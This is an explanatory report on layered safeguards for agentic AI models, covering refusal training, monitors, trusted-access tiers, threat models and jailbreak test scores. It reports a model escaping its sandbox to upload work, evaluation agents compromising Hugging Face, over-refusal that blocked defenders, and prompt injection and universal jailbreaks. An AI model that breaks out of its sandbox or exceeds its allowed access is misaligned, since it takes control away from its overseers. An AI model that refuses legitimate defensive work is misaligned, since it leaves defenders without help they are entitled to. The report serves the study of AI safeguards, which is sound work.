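# Safety stacks for agentic AI models: building them, testing them and the limits of refusal

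## What a safety stack is and why agents need one

A safety stack is the set of layered safeguards that a developer puts in and around an AI model to stop people from misusing it. Part of the stack is in the model itself, which is trained to decline certain requests. The rest consists of rules about who can use the model, programs that monitor traffic and can stop it, limits on what the model can access, and reviews of suspicious accounts. The term appears in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which OpenAI published with its GPT-5.6 models to describe their tests and safeguards.

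Developers build these stacks mainly to prevent extreme harm. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey of current practice by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, names cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from non-state actors. OpenAI's stack focuses on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

### From answering to acting

An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a browser, a shell (a window for typing commands to a computer) or a code editor. If someone with a leaking tap wants a plumber on Saturday, a chatbot answers once with advice on how to find one, and the person does the rest. An agent instead writes a tool call, in effect "search for plumbers near this address". Ordinary software runs the search and adds the listings to the text in front of the model. The model reads them and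 writes another call to open a firm's booking page. If Saturday is full, it tries another firm. This loop continues until the model has made a booking or stops without one, and a one-sentence request may take forty steps.

A chat answer about breaking into a server leaves the asker with the hard part of running the commands, interpreting the errors and trying again. An agent in such a loop does that part too. Each step can also look innocent on its own, since administrators scan networks and write scripts every day. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which deals with models that work for hours or days, OpenAI observes that many existing controls check single actions, either blocking a forbidden one or asking the user to approve a sensitive one. For long-running work, a safeguard also has to establish what outcome the whole sequence is heading for.

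The length of an attack also helps the defender. A jailbreak is an input built to make a model give help that its safeguards should prevent, such as a message that disguises a request for malware well enough that the model writes it. OpenAI reasons that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, so if an attacker needs a new jailbreak for every turn, the effort required grows exponentially with the number of turns. In a hypothetical case where a safeguard ends the run on 5% of harmful turns, at random, an attack of 100 such turns gets through with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, and the attacker needs about 170 attempts on average to succeed once.

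That sum holds only if safeguards fail at random, which they don't against a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak works across many prohibited requests without a redesign for each, so the same technique that gets a model to produce malware also gets it to give instructions for a toxin. If the jailbreak gets past the safeguard on the first turn, it will probably get past it on the rest. OpenAI therefore concentrates on blocking universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity and worries less about jailbreaks that unlock a single task.

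### Misuse, hijacking and overstepping

The plumber agent could do harm in several ways. Its user may misuse it, for example by telling it to pay with stolen card details. A stranger may hide text on a plumbing firm's web page that tells any visiting agent to send off the user's address book. Planted instructions like these are called a prompt injection, and an agent that follows them is working for the stranger. The model may also do harm that nobody intended, for example by forcing its way past the site's login to complete a booking it couldn't otherwise make.

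This last kind of overstepping has happened. OpenAI reports that during limited internal use, a long-running model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed-off environment meant to keep it away from outside systems, so it could upload its work to a public code repository. Earlier models had failed to find a way out and given up.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A pop-up that asks the user to confirm a payment protects the victim of a hijacking but doesn't stop the card thief, who will click yes. Banning the user stops the thief, at least for a while, but punishes the victim of a hijacking. When the model itself oversteps, there is no malicious user to ban. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the preparations for releasing its GPT-6 Astra model, treats malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as two pathways to harm and describes separate protections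 for each. From here on, this report focuses on misuse and covers hijacking where the same safeguards have to handle it.

### Dual use, and two ways for a monitor to be wrong

Much of the knowledge sought in harmful requests is dual use, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* gives the standard examples. Help in finding a software flaw is useful to both the defender who will fix it and the attacker who will exploit it, and help with biological research could also assist someone developing a pathogen. A developer who blocks all help on such topics will also block legitimate requests. Declining or blocking legitimate requests is called over-refusal.

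The same difficulty affects monitors. A monitor is an automated system, separate from the model's own judgement, that reads activity and can flag or block it. For example, it might halt a session when the agent starts probing a stranger's network. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 conversations are harmful, and that a monitor flags 480 conversations, including 80 of the harmful ones. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is only one in six, so most of the conversations it flags are harmless. Precision is this low, even though the monitor wrongly flags only 0.4% of harmless conversations, because harmful conversations are so rare.

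For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports recall of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity on deliberately difficult test sets, but it does not report precision. It also says that the cyber safeguards on Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, block roughly ten times as much "potentially harmful" activity as those on earlier models, and concedes that they create friction for benign users. Without precision figures, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the increase is attacks and how much is legitimate work.

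A developer can accept more false alarms to miss fewer real problems. OpenAI runs a monitoring system that looks for overstepping models. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the system's first stage is designed to catch as much as possible, even if that means more false alarms. Later, more expensive stages filter those out.

### The layers, in the order a request meets them

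Suppose a user asks an agent to find a way into the payroll server of a company he has nothing to do with, and to copy the files.

Access rules apply before the payroll thief types anything. They determine who may use which model and how strictly it is configured, based on facts that later layers cannot reliably infer from the text, such as a verified identity, an employer or a country. Under trusted access, a developer loosens some safeguards for users whose identity and purpose it has checked. OpenAI runs such programmes for security work and for biology, and continues monitoring in both. The payroll thief does not have trusted access, so he gets the default settings.

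Then he meets the model's trained refusal. This layer has the request in its full context, because the model that decides whether to refuse is the same one that would have to understand the task to do it. But it has little beyond the user's word to go on. If he claims to be the company's own security tester, the model can't call the company to check.

When a model fails to refuse, real-time monitors can still examine its output. A working hacking tool looks much the same whatever story the user told to get it, and a story that gets past the model won't necessarily get past a separate monitor. OpenAI added activation classifiers for two of the three GPT-5.6 models. These monitors read the model's internal signals while it generates an answer, so the system can pause the answer partway through.

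Limits on an agent's actions work without judging anyone's intentions. If the agent runs in an environment with no route to the payroll server, an attempt to break into that server fails, however persuasive the user was. These limits are most reliable when the developer runs the environment, because someone running an agent on their own computer can often loosen them.

The slowest layer is the review of accounts over time. A thief who splits the job across ten conversations, none of them alarming, may get past every other layer, and only comparing the ten reveals the whole job. OpenAI has automated systems that look for such patterns. Its account-level enforcement, meaning action against a user based on behaviour over time, ranges from extra monitoring to a ban, but the files may be gone before it happens.

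OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the stack differently, into four layers: alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Alignment covers both trained refusal and keeping a model within its instructions when nobody is attacking it. Sandboxing limits the model's actions. Blocking safeguards are closest to the real-time monitors. Monitoring is closest to the slower review, and also includes the watch OpenAI keeps on the models themselves.

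Access rules have no layer of their own in that account, probably because it begins with training, when a model has no outside users to vet, and follows the model through use by OpenAI's staff to public release. During training, OpenAI is less sure of a model's alignment and relies on sandboxing and monitoring; as access widens, alignment and system-level controls matter more. The scheme is also new. In August, OpenAI still listed three safeguards: monitoring, alignment and security measures. GovAI's survey groups safeguards differently, including filtering training data and evaluating models before release but giving no separate entry to limits on an agent's actions.

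### Defence in depth

In *Preventing AI Misuse*, Clifford tells policymakers that none of the available methods is wholly reliable. Engineers handle unreliable parts with defence in depth, which means using several barriers so that the failure of one does not by itself lead to harm. OpenAI adds that when one layer fails, another may at least limit the consequences or raise an alarm. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity evaluation compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. This was a case of agents overstepping rather than of misuse, but the same lesson applies to misuse.

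How much a second layer adds depends on whether it fails on the same inputs as the first. Say refusal misses 10% of harmful requests and a monitor misses 20%. If the misses are independent, 2% get past both. If the monitor misses every request that refusal misses, 10% get past both and the monitor adds nothing. OpenAI trains GPT-5.6's refusals in biology separately from its classifiers to make their failures less correlated. Even so, layers may not come close to failing independently against a skilled attacker. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in the cyber domain in every round of testing up to launch, though it had an inside view of the safeguards that ordinary attackers lack.

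### Risk levels and the releases behind them

OpenAI chooses how extensive a model's safety stack should be based on the model's rating under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's procedure for tracking capabilities that could lead to severe harm. The framework dates from December 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

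The two ratings that matter are High and Critical. In biology, High means a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI sometimes assigns this rating as a precaution, as it did for GPT-5, whose system card acknowledges that OpenAI had no definitive evidence of such a capability. In cybersecurity, GPT-5.6 is an example of a model between the two levels. It could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, but it failed to carry out complete attacks on well-protected targets on its own.

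OpenAI defines a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws previously unknown to the software's makers) of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development.

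| Date | Model | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology and chemistry |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (thinking version) | High in biology and chemistry |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity, the first at that level |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | High in both areas |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity, the first at that level |
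| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry |

Early chat models relied mainly on trained refusal, which made some sense when users could get only written answers. Later safety stacks developed alongside agents. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 extended the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, to a general-purpose model, according to AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card*. GPT-5.6 added activation classifiers. For Astra, OpenAI put more work into refusal again and gave its monitors a longer history of high-risk users' activity across conversations.

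Astra received its rating in tests by experts, where it chained unknown flaws in a hardened browser to fully compromise the underlying machine. Such a rating describes what a model can do, and the safety stack determines how much of that capability an ordinary user can access.

OpenAI published the system card for the successor models on 17 November 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in an internal test on recently disclosed browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran arbitrary code in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, though it solved none of the 15 hardest challenges in the evaluations. OpenAI tightened the default restrictions in response, and says the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for security work that its rules permit.

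## Deciding what to block, and for whom

To decide where the benefits of blocking dual-use help outweigh the drawbacks, a developer builds a threat model, which describes who might cause serious harm, how they would do it, and where an AI model would make the difference.

The developer starts by naming an actor, a target and a harm. In the payroll case, these are one man with little skill, a company's server and the theft of its staff records. The developer then lists the steps the man must take: find a flaw in the server, turn it into a way in, reach the files, copy them without setting off an alarm and find a buyer. For each step, the developer asks what holds him back today. He can already copy files, but he can't write an exploit, the code that turns a flaw into a way in. A model that writes the exploit removes the obstacle that was protecting the company. The developer should therefore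 block help with exploits and allow help with copying files, although both are part of the same crime.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex calls such obstacles "gating steps" and assesses them across whole campaigns rather than single acts. A campaign is a sustained operation that uses custom tools for large-scale espionage, disruption or theft. The card treats phishing, basic malware and opportunistic ransomware as ordinary abuse, outside this threat model.

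The same method leads to a different conclusion in biology, where the main actor is a novice trying to make a known biological or chemical agent. OpenAI worked with outside experts to map how someone might acquire or modify a respiratory virus, and uses the map to test its safeguards. OpenAI expects a novice to need repeated, tailored troubleshooting, so frequent refusals and bans should slow them down even if a single answer gets past the safeguards.

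### The cyber threat model for GPT-5.6

OpenAI gives priority to three attacks it would count as catastrophic. One is an intrusion into industrial control systems, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and power lines. Another is a self-spreading exploit that lets an attacker run commands remotely through widely used software. The last is an intrusion into international banking systems that costs billions of dollars.

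OpenAI has in mind existing mid-tier nation states, cyberterrorist groups and criminal operations. It thinks they lack some mix of skill, staff time, hardware and money, all of which they need to finish such an operation while evading the defenders.

GPT-5.6 provides part of what is missing. OpenAI describes its gains as broad but shallow, and says the model can keep searching for flaws and developing exploits for long periods, possibly against many weakly defended targets at once. OpenAI judges that this doesn't necessarily remove the obstacles to the three catastrophic attacks, especially when the target is well protected.

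One strong skill may not be enough to carry out an attack. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an attack on a power company requires a working exploit, weeks of undetected access and knowledge of the plant's equipment, and a group has a 10% chance of managing each. The group would succeed once in 1,000 tries. If a model raised the chance of getting the exploit to 90%, the group would succeed nine times in 1,000 and still fail more than 99% of the time. But a model that raised all three chances to 90% would bring the group's success rate to 73%.

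OpenAI also wants to stop moderately skilled individuals and small groups from attacking large numbers of weakly defended systems. Even a low success rate is enough for these attacks, because an attacker who tries 10,000 devices with a 0.5% chance at each still gets into about 50. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a case from February 2026 in which a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services for a widespread attack. The attacker reportedly got into devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. OpenAI's aim of stopping such attacks extends the threat model some way towards the opportunistic crime that the GPT-5.3-Codex card had set aside.

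### From threats to rules

The threat model identifies the risks, but to train a model and build monitors, developers also need a policy that sorts individual requests. OpenAI sorts security requests into low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use and harmful actions, which correspond roughly to permitted, restricted and prohibited work.

Under the GPT-5.6 version, anyone may use the model for security education, debugging, automating a company's security operations or human-led searches for flaws in code. Restricted work includes using agents to search for vulnerabilities at scale and developing exploit chains. Real-time monitors block this work for users without trusted access. Prohibited work includes building advanced malware and releasing it indiscriminately.

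What that policy permits depends largely on whether the work is "human-led." A person may ask about a suspicious function in a program, but using an agent to search a thousand programs overnight is restricted, even if both are looking for the same kind of flaw. This distinction follows from the threat model, in which attackers are short of staff time and an overnight agent would supply it.

What to block also depends on who owns the target. OpenAI prohibits chained exploitation of other people's live systems but lets vetted users develop exploit chains. The distinction is probably authorisation, but a model usually can't tell whether a user has it. The GPT-5.3-Codex card says that experts may disagree about how to label borderline cases even when they use the same taxonomy.

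The rules have tightened as the models have improved. In February 2026, logged-in users of GPT-5.3-Codex could use its high-risk dual-use abilities by default, and only frequent users of those abilities had to verify their identity. By July, GPT-5.6 users needed trusted access for scaled vulnerability research from the start.

OpenAI justified leaving the rest open by arguing that current models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks on hardened targets, so broad access did more good than harm. That argument was about one generation of models, and within two months OpenAI had rated Astra Critical. At first it limited access to the model's advanced security work to a small group of testers. It also set stricter limits for accounts it considered higher risk, so a user's record can reduce access as well as expand it.

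Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, blocks more by default. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the safeguards on its public models as conservative and says they block most cyber work. Users can still ask those models to review code, patch known problems, sort security alerts and look for vulnerabilities in source code they own.

### Requests that look the same from both sides

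OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". Under the policy, an attacker who pastes in someone else's program and calls it his own gets the same answer as the real owner, as long as the work stays small and human-led. OpenAI accepts this because many more people need the same help for ordinary maintenance.

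Suppose someone uploads a long log of commands from a break-in and asks what the intruder did and which passwords he reached. A security team needs this analysis after an attack, and an intruder whose own attempt failed halfway could want it too. The policy would seem to permit the defender's request, since it is routine security work, but the log is full of working attack code, and an automated filter may react to that code regardless of the question.

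A third request, from OpenAI's demonstrations, is for a tool that gets past a Mac's password protection and reads the login cookies stored in its browser. A company's testers might use it to learn what a thief could take from a stolen laptop, but a thief could use it too. Standard GPT-5.6 Sol refuses, while a specialised version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, writes the tool for users whom OpenAI has approved for offensive testing. The wording is the same in both cases, so the decision has to depend on something outside the request.

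### What trusted access checks and what it unlocks

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. In April it added verification tiers and reserved a specially trained model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for the highest tier. The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's wider effort to equip defenders. Since August it has had two main tiers, Blue and Red.

Individuals verify their identity, and organisations apply on behalf of their teams. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company also relies on account security, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal attestations, in which users declare that their work is authorised. Since 1 September, individual members have needed a hardware security key, a physical device that means a stolen password alone is not enough to log in. OpenAI is also restricting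 access for high-risk organisations and countries.

Daybreak Blue gives members the general models without the system-level filters that screen security requests. It is meant for common defensive work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking patches. The models keep their trained refusals, so they may still decline to run a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) against a live system. Daybreak Red offers models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less and do better at tasks such as exploit development.

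On an internal test of advanced requests, such as building exploit chains and getting around logins, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2.0% under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing the filters makes almost no difference for these requests because Sol refuses them anyway. The test doesn't measure how much Blue helps with everyday defence, where the filters may be the main obstacle.

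Trusted Access for Biology Research grew out of an earlier OpenAI scheme for life scientists. OpenAI admits organisations rather than individuals, and only after vetting the institution and reviewing the intended use. Members can get help that the default settings restrict, for example with troubleshooting experiments on respiratory viruses or scaling up a controlled process. OpenAI still blocks the highest-risk categories for members. It doesn't say why it admits only organisations. One plausible reason is that serious biology happens in laboratories with their own oversight, whereas independent researchers do a good deal of security work.

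Anthropic began much more narrowly. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). It considered the model too good at finding and exploiting flaws for a wide release. The limited release, called Project Glasswing, aimed to secure the world's most critical software before attackers had comparable tools. Mythos 5 also went to selected partners. A separate Cyber Verification Program loosened the safeguards on Anthropic's less capable Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams.

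In October Anthropic merged the two programmes into one with three tiers. All three include Mythos 5.1, and the tier now determines which uses the safeguards allow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) sets out the conditions, shown here beside OpenAI's.

| Access | Who can get it | What it opens | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Approved individuals and organisations | General models without system-level cyber filters | Requests that the model itself refuses |
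| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Approved users whose work includes advanced vulnerability research or red-teaming | Specialised cyber models | Unauthorised and malicious use |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research (OpenAI) | Vetted organisations | Higher-risk dual-use biology | The highest-risk categories |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Incident investigation, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Penetration tests and simulated attacks |
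| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations only | Authorised penetration tests and simulated attacks | Deploying ransomware, testing high-risk safety systems |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | A small group that Anthropic vets with the US government | Tests of systems such as power grids and flight controls | Very little |

Higher access tiers require stricter checks. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that Defense Access requires proof of identity, while Red Team Access also requires company verification and phishing-resistant login.

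Anthropic tested its access tiers by running Claude Opus 5.5 five times on each of the ten multistage cyber operations in a benchmark. Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34, or 68%. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) points out that this is effectively the same as the model's success rate without safeguards.

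An impostor with Defense Access would therefore be unlikely to complete such an operation, while one with Red Team Access could use nearly the whole model. At that level, protection against misuse depends almost entirely on vetting users and on detecting misuse afterwards through monitoring.

### What blocking costs defenders

The best-known case of over-refusal in security followed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The company's responders wanted AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried frontier models through commercial APIs, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and exploit code. The responders switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. They ran it on their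 own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

Hugging Face has not named the models that failed, so outsiders can't check which safeguard was triggered or whether a vetted account would have got through. The company stresses that it isn't arguing against safeguards on hosted models. But its complaint fits a wider pattern, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have been running into high refusal rates across frontier models.

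Trusted access partly solves this problem. Both companies list incident response among the uses they unlock, but a team has to join before it needs the help. Anthropic aims to answer Defense applications within a few days, while the Hugging Face intruder moved through several internal clusters in a weekend. SANS, a security training organisation, advises defenders to test a capable open-weight model in advance rather than rely on an exception process during an attack. Running a model locally also keeps stolen passwords and customer data on the team's own systems, whereas Anthropic's programme generally requires members to let it retain data so that it can monitor for misuse.

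Defenders who do get access find many flaws. Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, and Anthropic's scans of open-source software added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the total are rated high or critical. The partners' figures come from only 33 reports, and Anthropic thinks the true number is at least five times higher.

Finding flaws doesn't make anyone safer until someone fixes them. Punto Informatico reports that just over 9,300 patches have been released so far. In introducing a new programme for infrastructure and open-source defenders, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it has not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

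It is also hard to tell how many of these flaws the firms would have found anyway. A paper summarized in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* compared 13 large Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese technology firms, which had no access. It estimated that the Glasswing firms disclosed about 120% more flaws than they otherwise would have. The estimate fell to about 40% when the comparison group was 26 large firms outside China. The second comparison is probably fairer because the firms are more alike, but Anthropic chose the participants, and they may already have been improving faster.

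Open-weight models complicate the argument for gates because an attacker whom OpenAI turns away could use one instead. Mediafax reports that Vals, an AI evaluation company, tested whether models could break into simulated corporate networks. GPT-6 Sol with Daybreak access, a restricted OpenAI model, met about 81% of the objectives at $17 to $46 an attempt. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that anyone can download met 73% at $2 to $3 an attempt.

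The gap widened in the harder scenario, where the model had to pass through one company's network into another's. OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. Gates may therefore still withhold capabilities that matter for the catastrophic pathways, but they look much weaker as protection against mass attacks on poorly defended devices. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* presents restricted access as a way to use a limited "defender's window" before advanced offensive tools become widely available.

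### Who gets in, and who shouldn't have

By September 2026, thousands of defenders at 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). The organisations include security companies, defence organisations and law enforcement. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* adds NATO's communications agency, the EU's cybersecurity agency and national cyber agencies in France, Germany and Poland. These figures don't include how many applicants OpenAI rejected or how many members it later expelled, numbers that would be more useful for judging the vetting.

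In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI lists the remaining risks in its vetting, including malicious applicants who pass the checks, failures by the company that verifies identities, and banned users who return under new names. Each new member also adds another account that attackers would want to steal. The cover of the GAO assessment shows an attacker with a defender's stolen credential. Hardware keys make remote theft much harder, but they don't stop a dishonest employee who holds a valid key.

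Partners also extend access to organisations that would never apply themselves. Approved security firms can build Blue or Red access into their own products and services, and by September they were offering more than 35 of these. OpenAI therefore presumably depends partly on its partners to know who the customers are.

Stricter checks would keep out more impostors, but they would be hardest to pass for people without an institution behind them. An independent researcher with a record of reporting flaws can get Anthropic's Defense Access but not its Red Team tier. A small water utility may qualify but have nobody free to apply, let alone check what the model finds. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support for defenders short of resources. The support starts in the United States and is intended to last six months. Anthropic has begun offering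 free scans to open-source projects, and its programme for critical infrastructure sends engineers on site.

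## Training the model to refuse, and what refusal cannot do

Most users never apply for trusted access. For them, the model itself is the first layer to enforce the policy. Developers use refusal training to teach it to recognise and decline prohibited requests.

A new language model has only learned to predict text, so it may continue a recipe for a toxin as readily as any other recipe. Developers then train it to act as an assistant, which includes training it to refuse harmful requests. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the model usually learns to refuse by imitating example refusals, by earning rewards for answers that people prefer, or from judgements based on a written set of principles. The Forum regards it as an open question whether any of these methods is reliable.

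### How a model learns to refuse

Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests and to help with similar legitimate ones. A model trained only on the payroll thief's request, paired with a refusal, might learn to refuse anything that mentions a payroll server, including a question from the administrator who runs it. For biology, OpenAI starts from its threat scenarios and uses real requests, invented ones and mixtures of the two. For GPT-5.6, it added examples in areas where earlier models had refused too little or too much.

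OpenAI also trains its models to reason over the written policy, a method it calls deliberative alignment and first used for its o1 and o3 models. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the version used for GPT-5. OpenAI takes a request, attaches the policy for its category (privacy, for example, or illicit behaviour) and has a reasoning model consult the policy before answering. A second model, which also has the policy, filters out unsafe answers. OpenAI then removes the policy from the request and trains the new model to produce the same reasoning and answer. OpenAI wants the model to recall the relevant rule and apply it to requests nobody anticipated.

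Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes answers, automated graders score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For GPT-5, one grader gave each answer a safety score *s* between 0 and 1, and another gave it a helpfulness score *h* on the same scale. The reward was the product of the two:

r = h × s

Suppose a user asks how thieves steal cars (the scores here are invented). Step-by-step instructions are very helpful but clearly unsafe, so *h* is 0.9, *s* is 0 and the reward is 0. A flat refusal is perfectly safe but nearly useless, so *h* is 0.1, *s* is 1 and the reward is 0.1. An overview of commonly known methods, with advice on protecting a car, might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. Its reward of 0.6 is the highest, so the model learns to answer that way.

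With this formula, training could also favour a slightly unsafe answer over a safe one. If the grader gives such an answer 0.7 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness, its reward is 0.63, which is higher than the safe overview's. The model's behaviour near the boundary therefore depends on how much the safety grader deducts for small violations.

Developers also add attack examples to the training data. OpenAI uses attacker models, including one called GPT-Red, to generate jailbreaks, and trains its models to resist them. For an agent, the examples have to include actions as well as answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that since GPT-5.5 the company has used records of real cyber-related use to build practice environments where a model learns to avoid steps that would meaningfully increase cyber risk.

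### Giving the safe part of an answer

Earlier OpenAI models learned to either comply fully or refuse outright. To show the weakness of this approach, Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. The model fully answered the request that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. The information was equally dangerous in both cases, but o3 had learned to judge the apparent intent of the person asking.

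Under the newer method, which OpenAI calls safe-completion, the model judges its own answer instead. It can answer fully, give only general guidance, or decline while explaining why and suggesting an alternative. OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to match. The rule had depended on whether a request sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and now depends on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, for example through detailed procedures or troubleshooting. Stated intent still matters, so if a user announces a plan to blow up a building, the model should refuse even a question it would otherwise answer.

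To isolate the effect of the training method, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matching models, one with refusal training and one with safe-completion training, and ran them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The safe-completion model gave safer answers to dual-use prompts and did about as well as the other model on malicious ones. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of its answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful in 30%.

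The failures also became milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many ways besides safety training, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the method. OpenAI was also testing its own method, mostly with its own graders.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) steers the wording of a model's refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives, without changing which requests the model refuses.

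Partial answers are harder for agents than for chatbots. A chatbot can describe car theft in general terms, but an exploit that an agent writes either works or doesn't. Sometimes the agent can still do a safe part of the task, such as reporting a flaw and suggesting a patch without building the exploit, but often the user wants only the part that the policy prohibits.

### Reading the scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra

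GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.943 for safety on biology prompts that OpenAI classes as severe, so about 57 in 1,000 answers were unsafe. It scored 0.911 on dual-use prompts. On benign prompts, it scored 0.989 for avoiding over-refusal, so it wrongly declined about one harmless request in 90.

Unsafe-answer rates need to be read alongside over-refusal rates, because a model can get a perfect safety score by refusing everything. GPT-5.4 wrongly refused 30.4% of the benign biology prompts, while Sol refused only 1.1%. Over the same period, the share of severe prompts that received an unsafe answer rose from 3.9% to 5.7%. OpenAI called the change from GPT-5.5 to Sol a slight safety regression alongside a meaningful reduction in over-refusal.

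In cybersecurity, Sol scored 0.981 on data from real use and 0.998 on synthetic data. A model may do well on synthetic requests partly because they resemble the synthetic requests in its training. OpenAI later described its newer practice environments as much more realistic than its earlier synthetic ones.

OpenAI published no matching over-refusal score for Sol in cybersecurity, the area where defenders complain most about blocked work. It also didn't say how many prompts each set contained. The biology prompts came from synthetic data, red-teaming and real use, so the scores don't predict how often ordinary users get unsafe answers. The scores also measure the model without its monitors, so they don't give the failure rate of the whole stack.

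Conditions are very different when an attacker keeps rewriting a request until it works. OpenAI partly measures how the model handles such attacks by using a fixed set of jailbreaks written by its attacker models. The table shows the results beside the ordinary biology scores, all as percentages.

| Test of the model alone | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe biology prompts answered safely | 95.8 | 94.3 | 99.8 |
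| Dual-use biology prompts answered safely | 92.6 | 91.1 | 97.0 |
| Benign biology prompts not over-refused | 91.7 | 98.9 | 97.8 |
| Severe biology jailbreaks refused | 12.1 | 10.3 | 98.2 |
| Cyber jailbreaks refused | 57.0 | 59.0 | 91.5 |

In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI presented the rise from 59% to 91.5% on the cyber jailbreaks as evidence that Astra refuses more robustly. But according to the system card, attacker models wrote these prompts specifically to beat earlier OpenAI models, so a low score for Sol was to be expected. The test could therefore show a large improvement even if Astra were only slightly more robust.

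Two details still suggest that the improvement is real. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, so Astra can't simply have memorised them. The 95% confidence intervals are also far apart, at 53.9% to 64.1% for Sol and 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra. It is still unknown how Astra would score on a set of prompts written to beat it. OpenAI reports improvement against attackers that adapt during a conversation, but its searches for new techniques still found jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits. It says it has since added mitigations.

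SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, tested Astra on biology with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, and allowed 95.3% of benign requests, down from 99% for Sol. Some of the gap between the 82.9% and Astra's 99.8% probably reflects disagreement over which requests a model should refuse, because a developer's safety score measures compliance with the developer's own policy.

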